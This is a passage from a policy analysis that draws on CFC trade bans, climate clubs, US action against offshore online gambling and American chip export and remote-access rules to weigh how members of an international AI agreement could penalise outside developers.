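The ban on trade with non-parties could do little to stop CFC smuggling, because much of the supply came from parties to the treaty. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, rich countries could still make some for them, and Russia was producing CFCs in breach of its obligations. Trade in recycled CFCs was also legal, so smugglers relabelled new CFCs as recycled. They also declared shipments to be in transit and then sold them on the way.

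The parties responded in 1997 by requiring licences for trade among themselves. They also agreed, in UNEP's *Article 4A*, that a party still producing a chemical after its phase-out date must not export used or recycled stocks of it. They rejected a proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system. EIA (2025), a briefing by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, describes a later study of licensing in 20 countries. The systems varied widely, and few countries had checked whether theirs worked. Members of an AI agreement would have the same problem if they sold chips to one another and a dealer then resold them to an outsider.

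### Nordhaus's climate club

Economists explain treaties of this kind with the theory of clubs, groups whose members share the cost of something and can exclude or penalise those who do not pay. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) applies the theory to carbon emissions. In its simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy multiplied by the worldwide harm from a tonne of emissions. If a tonne does $25 of harm and the country has a tenth of the world economy, it sets a price of $2.50. Voluntary agreements barely raise prices above this level. As more countries join, the price that all members should charge rises, until a member gains by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts for free. Only coalitions of two or three countries are stable in the model.

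Nordhaus proposes that club members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country then joins if the trade losses it would avoid, plus any trade gains from membership, exceed what it would save by ignoring the club's carbon price. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, it is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out, and would gain $36.7 billion from charging the tariff to the remaining non-members if it joined. Joining would therefore leave it $44.1 billion better off.

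Most of that swing comes from the tariff the United States would charge, a gain that depends on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Even without that gain, the $15.6 billion penalty would outweigh the $8.2 billion saving. A trade war would shrink the margin further. The 2026 climate-club proposal accepts that American participation, or at least the absence of American countermeasures, may be crucial.

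Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. With no tariff, no region joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, every region joined once the tariff was 2% or more. At $50, a 5% tariff secured over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join. With mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because many regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join.

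The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the loss from a given tariff stays the same. A tariff that persuades a state to adopt a low carbon price may therefore not persuade it to adopt a high one. AI agreements probably have a similar problem, since penalties that persuade a state to license its developers might not persuade it to stop its largest training runs.

A penalty on only the offending product is usually weaker than a broader one. Nordhaus found that duties on the carbon content of imports do little to make countries join. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so such duties would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, estimated that the best possible carbon border taxes would achieve only 3.4% of what ideal worldwide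 carbon pricing could. A climate club did much better in their model, although Linares (2025), in a blog post about the paper, questions whether one is realistic. Article 4 was narrow too, but it threatened trade in refrigerators and electronics, which countries trade heavily. A ban on AI services alone would hurt a host state only if its developers earned a lot abroad.

Nordhaus left out payments between countries because a majority could always propose a new division of the money and break up the agreement. The Montreal Protocol included such payments and survived, although the OECD observes that they turned each change in the rules into a negotiation about money.

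### When staying out pays

An outside developer can make a similar calculation. Let R be its yearly revenue if it follows the limits and sells everywhere, m the share of that revenue from member states, and G its yearly gain from ignoring the limits, through lower costs and better models. Some member customers will evade the ban, so let l be the fraction of member sales that continues despite it. If extra customers cost almost nothing to serve, staying out costs the developer (1 − l)mR a year in lost profit. Staying out pays when G is larger than that, or equivalently when l is greater than 1 − G/(mR).

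Suppose the developer earns $10 billion a year, $6 billion of it from members, and would gain $2 billion by ignoring the limits. A ban that stopped all sales to members would cost it $6 billion, so it would be $4 billion better off complying. If half of those sales continued despite the ban, the ban would cost $3 billion and the developer would still be better off complying. If two thirds continued, the ban would cost $2 billion and the developer would break even. If more than two thirds continued, it would earn more by staying out.

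The break-even point moves quickly with the other two numbers:

| Yearly gain from ignoring the limits | Break-even leakage if members provide 60% of revenue | Break-even leakage if members provide 30% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 83% | 67% |
| $2 billion | 67% | 33% |
| $4 billion | 33% | None: staying out pays even under a perfect ban |
| $8 billion | None: staying out pays even under a perfect ban | None: staying out pays even under a perfect ban |

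Leakage of two thirds is unlikely for a developer that sells mainly to large companies, but more plausible for one that sells subscriptions to individuals.

Suppose that ignoring the limits also gives the developer a 1% chance each year of building a system worth $1 trillion to it. Its expected gain rises from $2 billion to $12 billion a year, twice the cost of a perfect ban, so better enforcement in the members' markets cannot deter it. Even a 0.4% chance would raise the gain to the cost of a perfect ban. In the 1% case, members would have to add penalties worth at least $6 billion a year, perhaps with a tariff on everything the host state exports, or make the developer less likely to succeed.

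Chip controls could lower the yearly chance. If they cut it from 1% to 0.3%, the expected gain would fall to $5 billion, and a market ban that let through less than about 17% of sales would work again. But the developer and its host will use their own estimate of the chance, which is likely to be optimistic if they have chosen to race.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

CFCs travel in cylinders that customs officers can find and test, yet smugglers still moved thousands of tonnes a year. A trained model can cross a border as a file, so Article 4 is a better guide to controls on chips, which are physical goods, than to bans on models. Chips are still a harder case than CFCs in one way, because a smuggled chip can be used for training runs for years, whereas a smuggled cylinder is empty after refilling some air conditioners.

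The ozone treaty also restricted chemicals that had substitutes, such as those used to refrigerate food. An AI company can replace some large models with smaller or more specialised ones, but if an agreement bans the most capable general systems, no permitted system is a substitute. The lack of a substitute also makes long delays for late joiners dangerous. Developing countries had ten extra years to phase out CFCs, and between 1986 and 1994 consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95% in China and 193% in India. The ozone layer could withstand this increase because rich countries were cutting much larger amounts. A ten-year exemption from a limit on training runs would give a developer time to build what the agreement was meant to prevent.

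A country that kept its CFCs gained cheap refrigeration but no power over other countries. The 24 countries still outside in 1997 did damage roughly in proportion to their small consumption. With AI, one holdout could matter more than all the members together if it built a system that gave it a decisive military or economic advantage. Nordhaus left sudden catastrophe out of his model and noted that it would raise different design problems. The incentive to hold out on AI also grows as others stop, because each rival that quits training large models improves the last developer's chance of winning alone. With CFCs the incentive shrank, since the remaining users were left with an obsolete technology and a shrinking market.

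## Offshore internet gambling and the American market

Online gambling is a closer analogy to a hosted AI model than the goods restricted by the Montreal Protocol, which customs officers could inspect at a port. The service arrives over the internet, and the company can keep its staff and computers in a country that permits the business. From the late 1990s, companies in small, permissive jurisdictions took bets from Americans, although the US government considered this a crime.

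One of these havens was Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 70,000 people. According to *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl 2009), its online gambling industry had 93 licensed organisations in 2001 and employed 1,900 people, more than any other industry except tourism. By one bank's estimate, Americans provided 60% of the world's online gambling revenue in 2003. Online casinos were cheap to start. One cost $1.5 million to develop and employed 17 people, whereas an American resort casino could cost $300 million to build.

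### Why the United States turned to payments

The US Justice Department first tried prosecution under the Wire Act of 1961, which forbids certain bets over wire communications. It argued that the law covered foreign websites with American customers. In 1998 prosecutors charged 21 US citizens connected with offshore sites. One of them, Jay Cohen, ran the World Sports Exchange from Antigua and returned to the US to fight the case. He lost in 2000 and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. The other 20 pleaded guilty, had their cases dropped or stayed abroad as fugitives.

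The prosecutions did not stop offshore internet gambling. By 2005 at least 2,300 gambling sites were earning $12 billion a year, at least half of it from the United States. The law that the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes for AI researchers abroad has the same weakness, because a laboratory can replace researchers who want to return home with others who do not.

Congress therefore targeted payments. It found, in text now part of the U.S. Code, that gamblers mostly paid by card and wire transfer and that traditional law enforcement was often inadequate across borders. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, attached to a port-security bill in 2006, forbids gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for unlawful internet bets. It also required regulators to make payment companies block the transactions, but it did not change which bets were legal.

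The Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities* explains how the blocking works. Each card transaction carries one code for the type of merchant and another showing whether the card was physically present. If the codes indicate a gambling business and an absent card, the customer's bank can refuse the payment automatically. The other four payment systems that the rule covers (cheques, wire transfers, automated bank transfers and money-transmitting businesses) have no such codes, so companies mainly check their business customers when they open accounts. A bank is not liable for blocking a payment it reasonably believes is unlawful, which gives banks a reason to refuse doubtful payments.

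The rule leaves gaps. For an ordinary wire transfer, the duty falls on the bank that receives the money, but if an American wires $500 to a casino's account in Antigua, the receiving bank is in Antigua. The Act put its duties on payment companies in the United States and, unlike secondary sanctions, did not threaten foreign banks. Wohl notes that gambling sites could also disguise card payments or use online payment services as intermediaries.

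### Which companies left

The largest listed companies gave up the American market before the blocking system existed. Card Player reported that on 2 October 2006, the first trading day after Congress passed the bill, shares in PartyGaming fell from 107 pence to 45 and those in 888 Holdings from 146.5 pence to 108.25. PartyGaming lost about $3.8 billion in market value, according to New York Times figures cited by Baptist Press. Both companies, which were based in Gibraltar, said they would stop taking American bets if the president signed the bill.

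PartyGaming depended more on the American market than 888 did. It earned about 75% of its revenue in the United States, according to Marketing Week's *Twelve months on*, whereas 888 told the London Stock Exchange that its American share was 52% in the first half of 2006 (The Register, 2006). A third company, Sportingbet, lost 95% of its profit almost overnight, according to Marketing Week.

These companies probably left in 2006 because their directors feared prosecution and their shareholders feared the fines. Bank filters cannot explain the departures, because regulators did not publish the final payment rule until November 2008, and most banks had until June 2010 to comply, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Introduction* to the regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Internet Gambling* lists a wide range of federal offences that prosecutors could charge, including laundering gambling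 proceeds, depositing more than $10,000 of them, and helping someone else to break the gambling laws.

American play fell sharply at first. Traffic to the ten largest gambling sites dropped 56% in October 2006, according to Nielsen/NetRatings figures in *Online Poker Playing Halved in October* (2006). PartyGaming's poker site went from 7.5 million users in September to 2.5 million in October. These figures count visitors, not money, and cover only one month. They may understate the fall at sites that left the American market, since the Act became law only on 13 October, but they miss any players who moved to smaller sites.

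PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which were privately owned, kept accepting American players. Each competitor that left made the market more attractive to them. A company that defies a ban can therefore sell more in the banned market than it did before (leakage above 100%), because it gains customers from companies that obey. A ban on outside AI services could have the same effect. Developers with listed shares and offices in member states would leave first, and some of their customers would move to developers that cared less about the law.

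American prosecutors took four and a half years to act against the companies that stayed in the American market. In April 2011 they unsealed charges against eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt and a third site, Absolute Poker. They alleged that the sites had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases from invented online shops and invested in small, struggling banks that agreed to process the money. Courts froze more than 75 bank accounts in 14 countries, and the government seized the sites' web addresses. PokerStars and Full Tilt then stopped offering real-money games to Americans.

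PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing. The US government received $547 million, and the rest repaid Full Tilt's customers abroad. PartyGaming had already agreed in 2009 to pay $105 million over its American business before the Act, so leaving the American market had not cleared its past liability. The United States eventually pushed the biggest poker sites out, but an AI developer could fund several generations of models from four and a half years of sales.

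### Antigua's complaint

In 2003 Antigua brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), known as DS285, arguing that the American ban broke world trade law. The case depended on the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), under which each country lists the services it will open to foreign suppliers and any limits it wants to keep. For "other recreational services (except sporting)", the United States had written "None" under limits on market access, which meant it had promised full access.

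The American government replied that it had never intended to include gambling. The first internet casino opened in 1995, a year after the United States made its commitments. The WTO panel had some sympathy but held that a country's private intentions could not decide what its commitments meant. The United States also argued that its laws did not set a quota, one of the limits the agreement forbids. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, ruled in *United States* (2005) that a total ban has the same effect as a quota of zero.

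The remaining defense was Article XIV of GATS, which lets a country break a commitment if it needs to do so to protect public morals or maintain public order. To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges weigh the importance of the interest, how much the measure contributes to protecting it and how much it restricts trade. If the complaining country proposes a less restrictive alternative, they also consider whether it is reasonably available.

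The panel had found that the American laws failed the necessity test because the United States refused to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding, since negotiations have an uncertain outcome and judges cannot compare them with a law already in force. It accepted that online gambling raised special concerns about fraud, money laundering, addiction and children, because bets were fast, anonymous and easy to place from home. Antigua had suggested no other workable alternative, so the laws passed the test.

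The American laws failed the next test, set by the opening paragraph of Article XIV, which lawyers call the chapeau. It forbids a country to apply an exception in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries, or that disguises a restriction on trade. The United States said its laws banned remote betting by everyone, but another law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or over the internet. The government replied that this was a civil law and could not override the criminal bans. This did not persuade the judges, and the United States had not offered the fallback argument that any discrimination was justified.

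Antigua also complained that the United States had not prosecuted some American betting companies. The panel agreed, based on five companies, but the Appellate Body rejected the panel's finding because so few cases could not establish a pattern. It said that without better evidence, the panel should have relied on the wording of the laws, which did not distinguish between American and foreign suppliers.

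The United States could have complied by banning online horse-race betting at home or by opening it to foreigners, but it did neither. Off-track and online betting on horses brought in $3 billion in 2005, so a domestic industry had a lot to lose from a ban. In 2007, after a second panel had ruled against it, the government withdrew its gambling commitment. Wohl reports that no WTO member had previously done this in response to a ruling. The agreement allows withdrawal if the country compensates those affected, so the United States promised Australia, Canada, the European Union and Japan continued access to its markets for other services, such as warehousing and technical testing.

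### Twenty-one million dollars a year

Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by suspending $3.443 billion a year in trade obligations. The United States said the right figure was $500,000. They disagreed mainly about what would have happened if the United States had complied. According to the WTO arbitrators' decision, Antigua assumed full access to American gamblers, while the United States assumed access only for bets on horse races.

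The arbitrators counted only horse racing. Wohl sets out their calculation, which compared Antigua's gambling revenue in 2001 with its revenue in the next five years and estimated the loss in two ways:

| Step | From total revenue | From revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss, 2002–2006 | $304 million | $196 million |
| After allowing for Antigua's shrinking share of the region's market | $164 million | $128 million |
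| Horse racing only, at 11% of gambling | $18 million | $14 million |
| After adding growth in American demand | $23 million | $18 million |

Averaging the last two figures and rounding up gave $21 million. The data were poor. Another estimate in Wohl's article puts the industry's peak revenue at only $90 million, in 1999, which is hard to reconcile with a yearly loss of $304 million. But counting only horse racing mattered more than any error in the data, since it cut the award by about nine tenths.

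Antigua had no easy way to collect even that. It bought about half its imports from the United States, so tariffs would have hurt its own consumers, and they would have put little pressure on the United States, which sent it less than 0.02% of its exports. The arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to suspend American copyrights, patents and trademarks. Raja, in *DSB authorizes Antigua sanctions in US gambling dispute*, reported the WTO's final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua had still not used it by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). Wohl had pointed out that Antigua might hesitate because ignoring American patents could scare off foreign investors and end its trade preferences in the United States. In December 2023 Antigua News (2023) reported that the United States had still paid no compensation.

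A small host state could therefore win a case against an AI ban and gain very little. A large one could do more damage, because retaliation is supposed to match the trade lost. Suppose an outside developer earned $6 billion a year from members before a ban. If judges found the whole ban unlawful, the developer's host state might claim about $6 billion a year in retaliation. If they objected only to an exemption that affected a twentieth of those sales, the claim would be nearer $300 million.

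### Would a ban on outside AI be lawful?

Members would first have to check their existing commitments. Sekine argues in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the rules on goods apply to AI built into a robot or a car, and the rules on services to AI that a company supplies as a service. It is unclear which rules apply to products that companies can supply in either form. A chatbot sold over the internet would probably count as a service. Many countries committed in the 1990s to opening their computer services markets, long before anyone sold language models, and the gambling case suggests that they could not escape those commitments by saying they hadn't foreseen such a product.

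A member would then need an exception, possibly on grounds of public morals, public order, or the protection of human life or health. Sekine expects the necessity test to be the biggest hurdle, and the purpose members give for the ban could decide the result. If they say the ban protects their residents from unsafe models, its contribution is direct, because fewer residents will use them. If the stated purpose is to stop dangerous training abroad, members have to show that lost sales slow the developer, which is doubtful when a government funds the developer.

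The security exception is narrower than it sounds. One part covers action "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A WTO panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that political or economic differences were not enough to count as an emergency. Another panel read the exception somewhat more broadly and did not require a military threat. Sekine doubts that this part could justify ordinary AI regulation in peacetime. Members could argue that a race to superintelligence is an emergency. They would have an easier case if the UN Security Council ordered the ban, because another part of the exception covers duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace. But if the country hosting the developer had a permanent seat on the Council, it could veto the order.

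The non-discrimination test favours rules about what a developer does over rules about where it comes from. A ban on selling any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP unless inspectors have approved the training run would resemble the American gambling laws. Those laws banned remote betting whatever its source, so the Appellate Body saw no need to examine Antigua's own industry. If members instead banned the sale of models from a named country, they would have to explain why they excluded a careful developer there while admitting a careless one elsewhere.

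The EU's AI Act is a rule of the first kind because it sets requirements for any company that supplies AI in the EU. Sekine concludes that the Act can be compatible with WTO law, but he assumes that it does not discriminate and warns that a rule that is neutral on paper can still discriminate in practice. The first ban could do so if inspectors approved training runs only in the agreement's member states, because a developer abroad could not comply however safe its model was.

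The state certificates that Trager and colleagues propose fall between the two. Any state could earn one, but a developer that met every standard would still be shut out if its government had none. The host state could then offer to let members inspect the developer directly, the kind of alternative that Antigua never found. If the host refused inspections, members could reasonably answer that they had no other way to check the developer.

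Exemptions for members' own companies would be the equivalent of the American exemption for betting on horse races. A member might let its companies keep selling large models trained before the agreement while banning outsiders' new ones, or excuse a favoured national company from inspection. Either would undermine a claim that the ban was about safety. Aaronson (2025) warns in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that business leaders may press governments to limit foreign competitors, and that excluding foreign firms or restricting chip exports may break the rules against discrimination. To defend a ban, members would have to apply it to their own companies first, even when those companies objected.

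### Customers, investors and states

Payment blocking suits gambling because casinos need small payments from many people. A company that earned $1.5 billion from $50 deposits would have to process 30 million of them, and each would give a bank a chance to notice. An AI laboratory could receive the same sum in one transfer from a ministry or a few from investors. It could also give its chatbot away to attract users, leaving no user payments to block.

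AI sales would also be harder to recognise than gambling sales. Card companies already had a code for gambling merchants, but a business that resells a model from outside the agreement can describe itself as a software company.

The two bans also differ in purpose. The American government mainly wanted to stop people in the United States from gambling, so each blocked payment served its aim directly. Blocked payments would do less for members of an AI agreement meant to stop training abroad. Antigua wanted jobs and income from its casinos, which depended on foreign gamblers, whereas a host government may want a powerful AI system for its own use.

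## American controls on chips sold or rented to Chinese developers

A government that wants an AI system for its own use does not need foreign customers, but it needs good chips, which very few countries can make. The United States has used this dependence against Chinese developers since October 2022. It first restricted chip sales to China. It then restricted sales to Chinese companies in other countries and, in November 2026, chip rentals to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, in each case to close a gap that buyers were already using.

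### How American law follows a chip abroad

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Nvidia designs them in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese manufacturer builds them into servers and ships them to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The chips never enter the United States, but the seller may still need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office.

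The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule. It covers a foreign-made product that is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. Nvidia's chips meet this test because TSMC makes them from an American design, partly with American machines. The rule has several versions, and the one for advanced chips applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. American controls therefore also apply if the Malaysian company resells its servers to a buyer in Vietnam.

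Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's power, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS measures power as *total processing performance* (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H200, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

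The strictest destination rules apply to China, Macau and the other countries under American arms embargoes, which US export law calls Country Group D:5. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). For example, a seller needs a licence to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if the chips will stay in Malaysia.

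This makes the seller responsible for finding out who owns its customer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) advises exporters to trace ownership to the people who ultimately benefit. But tracing ownership won't reveal a Chinese developer that rents the chips from an independent Malaysian buyer.

BIS can also restrict individual companies by adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may receive controlled goods only under licence. BIS often refuses the licence. It can list a company in any country, including one that only helped someone else get chips. The people behind a listed company can get around the listing by setting up another company, which can trade until BIS finds it.

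American police cannot search a warehouse in Johor, Malaysia, so the controls depend mainly on Nvidia, TSMC and the server makers refusing suspicious orders. These companies have a lot to lose in the United States if they fill such orders. A foreign buyer that breaks the rules mostly risks losing its future supply of chips. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to stay in business, but it does little to deter one set up for a single shipment.

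### From the first controls to the H200

The controls of October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. They defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed those links and kept selling in China. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on one of these modified chips, the H800. A year later, BIS removed the link-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and added the headquarters rule. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

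Later rules moved up the supply chain. In December 2024 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) and restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025 it tightened the rules for factories that make chips to other companies' designs, after processors that TSMC had made for one Chinese customer were found in products of Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires these factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

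That month the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters were then unsure which older rules still applied, and some chips may have gone to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as a result. The guidance of 31 May 2026 resolved this uncertainty a year later. Nobody knows how many chips were exported in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and the guidance did not require data centres to stop using them.

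In January 2026 the government opened the Chinese market to chips about as powerful as the H200. Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) explains that BIS, which had generally refused licences for such chips, would now consider each application on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds the TPP limit, with the B200 chip at about 36,000.

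The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what the seller ships to American customers. An independent laboratory has to check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer has to screen remote users. These conditions protect American supply better than they limit Chinese training. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could have sent 200,000 to China. Those chips would complete the relocated laboratory's run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks at the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.

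China bought few H200s. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips, so it discouraged its laboratories from buying H200s even though they were better than anything available at home.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers hide their shipments, so the scale of chip smuggling has to be estimated. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The estimate uses a model of the production and destination of every AI chip, built by SemiAnalysis, a company that researches the chip industry. The figure leaves out chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules.

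If each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. Such a model estimates production more reliably than destinations, because few factories make the chips and a smuggler's paperwork will show a legal destination. SemiAnalysis also sells the model rather than publishing it for others to check. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the true number would be more than twice the 29,000 chips that the relocated laboratory needed.

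Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing. The two need different remedies. Customs checks and audits can catch smuggled servers but not rented ones, which stay at their declared locations. A ban on renting would not affect servers already in China.

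According to Grunewald, Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and US officials suspect it of smuggling some chips into China. The total may be larger, since Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. Jing Yang, a journalist who has covered the case, sees a $7.5 billion gap in the chips as a sign of other intermediaries, according to Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*.

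The case also shows the risk of relying on sellers to enforce the rules. Grunewald writes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling while he lobbied to sell more chips to China. After Singapore detained the Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the American officials investigating the company to ask what was happening. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a wider American debate about whether the government was doing enough. An AI agreement would rely on the same few sellers, so it would need its own records of where their chips go.

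### Why renting was legal

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could usually rent chips abroad that it could not buy. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed in the data centre, and only instructions and results crossed the border. The advice made sense when customers rented computers to run payrolls, but less so once the results could include a trained AI model.

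Chinese developers rented American chips on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Alibaba and ByteDance trained language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. If Tencent used all 15,000 chips for one training run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months. A developer outside an AI agreement could therefore train a leading model without importing chips.

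The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that renting chips had become one of the easiest ways around the controls. The institute adds that a rule against renting changes the regulator's job, because officials have to monitor how a data centre uses its chips for years after they approve the shipment.

### The rule on rented computing

BIS published a rule in response on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. According to the press release from BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

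Under the rule set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule does not treat renting itself as an export. BIS will decide applications case by case. Under American export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

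If the owner of the Johor data centre tells the server maker that half the chips are for a developer in Hangzhou, the server maker needs a licence before it ships them. If the owner instead signs up the developer a year after delivery, the owner needs the licence, because the rule also covers later changes of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. The rule also applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

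The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so the Johor data centre needs a licence to rent its machines to a reseller in Singapore if it knows the reseller will rent them on to a developer in Hangzhou. The data centre also has to check who owns its customers, but a reseller with no Chinese owners could still hide who is using the machines.

A significant volume means more than 12 million units of TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A developer that split one training run between three sites would probably link them in this way. If the three sites were unconnected and ran separate projects, the threshold would apply to each one separately.

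The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption is hard to police because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. ByteDance does both kinds of work, so a data centre operator that wanted to serve it under the exemption would need to know what ByteDance was running, which cloud companies normally avoid finding out. The parties to an AI agreement that exempted harmless uses would also have to choose between trusting customers and inspecting their work.

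Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", which means they could lose access to new chips. The threat should work on an operator that needs Nvidia's next generation to stay competitive, but an operator that has already bought its chips and has one rich customer might accept that risk.

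A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if certain reports are filed, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company can therefore supply its own data centre in Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption may make inspection simpler, but it also gives Malaysia a reason to see the rule as protectionism.

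The United States can penalise governments as well as companies. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse status under American export law. Trager and colleagues' certificates would put similar pressure on governments to police their own companies, but under a standard those governments had agreed to.

The rule could face legal challenges. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about whether earlier data-centre deals were lawful are contestable. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the government direct authority over remote access and make such disputes less important.

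### The American threshold and a treaty limit

A data centre would reach the threshold of 12 million TPP with about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Because the threshold is set in total computing power, using fewer, faster chips would not help a data centre stay under it. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would come to about 45 times the threshold.

At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 760 H100s do about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second:

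| Training run | Time on 760 H100s | Role in the draft agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 9 hours | MIRI's draft starts to require approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | 4 days | MIRI's limit on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 38 days | MIRI's ban; Trager and colleagues' licence |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | A little over a year | Highest threshold in Scholefield and colleagues' review |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About ten years | Common threshold for extra scrutiny when Belfield wrote |

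The American threshold would therefore seriously hinder a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but barely affect one of 10²⁴. A developer that stayed just below the threshold could complete nine runs a year that broke a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, without any data centre needing a licence. Training with 8-bit numbers, as some developers already do, could halve the time again, because an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones and its TPP stays the same.

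Members would have to set the threshold at about 80 H100s, or 1.3 million TPP, to make a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP take at least a year. Many universities and medium-sized companies rent that much, so cloud companies would have to check far more customers, most of them harmless. The sixteen-chip limit in MIRI's draft is lower still, about a fiftieth of the American threshold.

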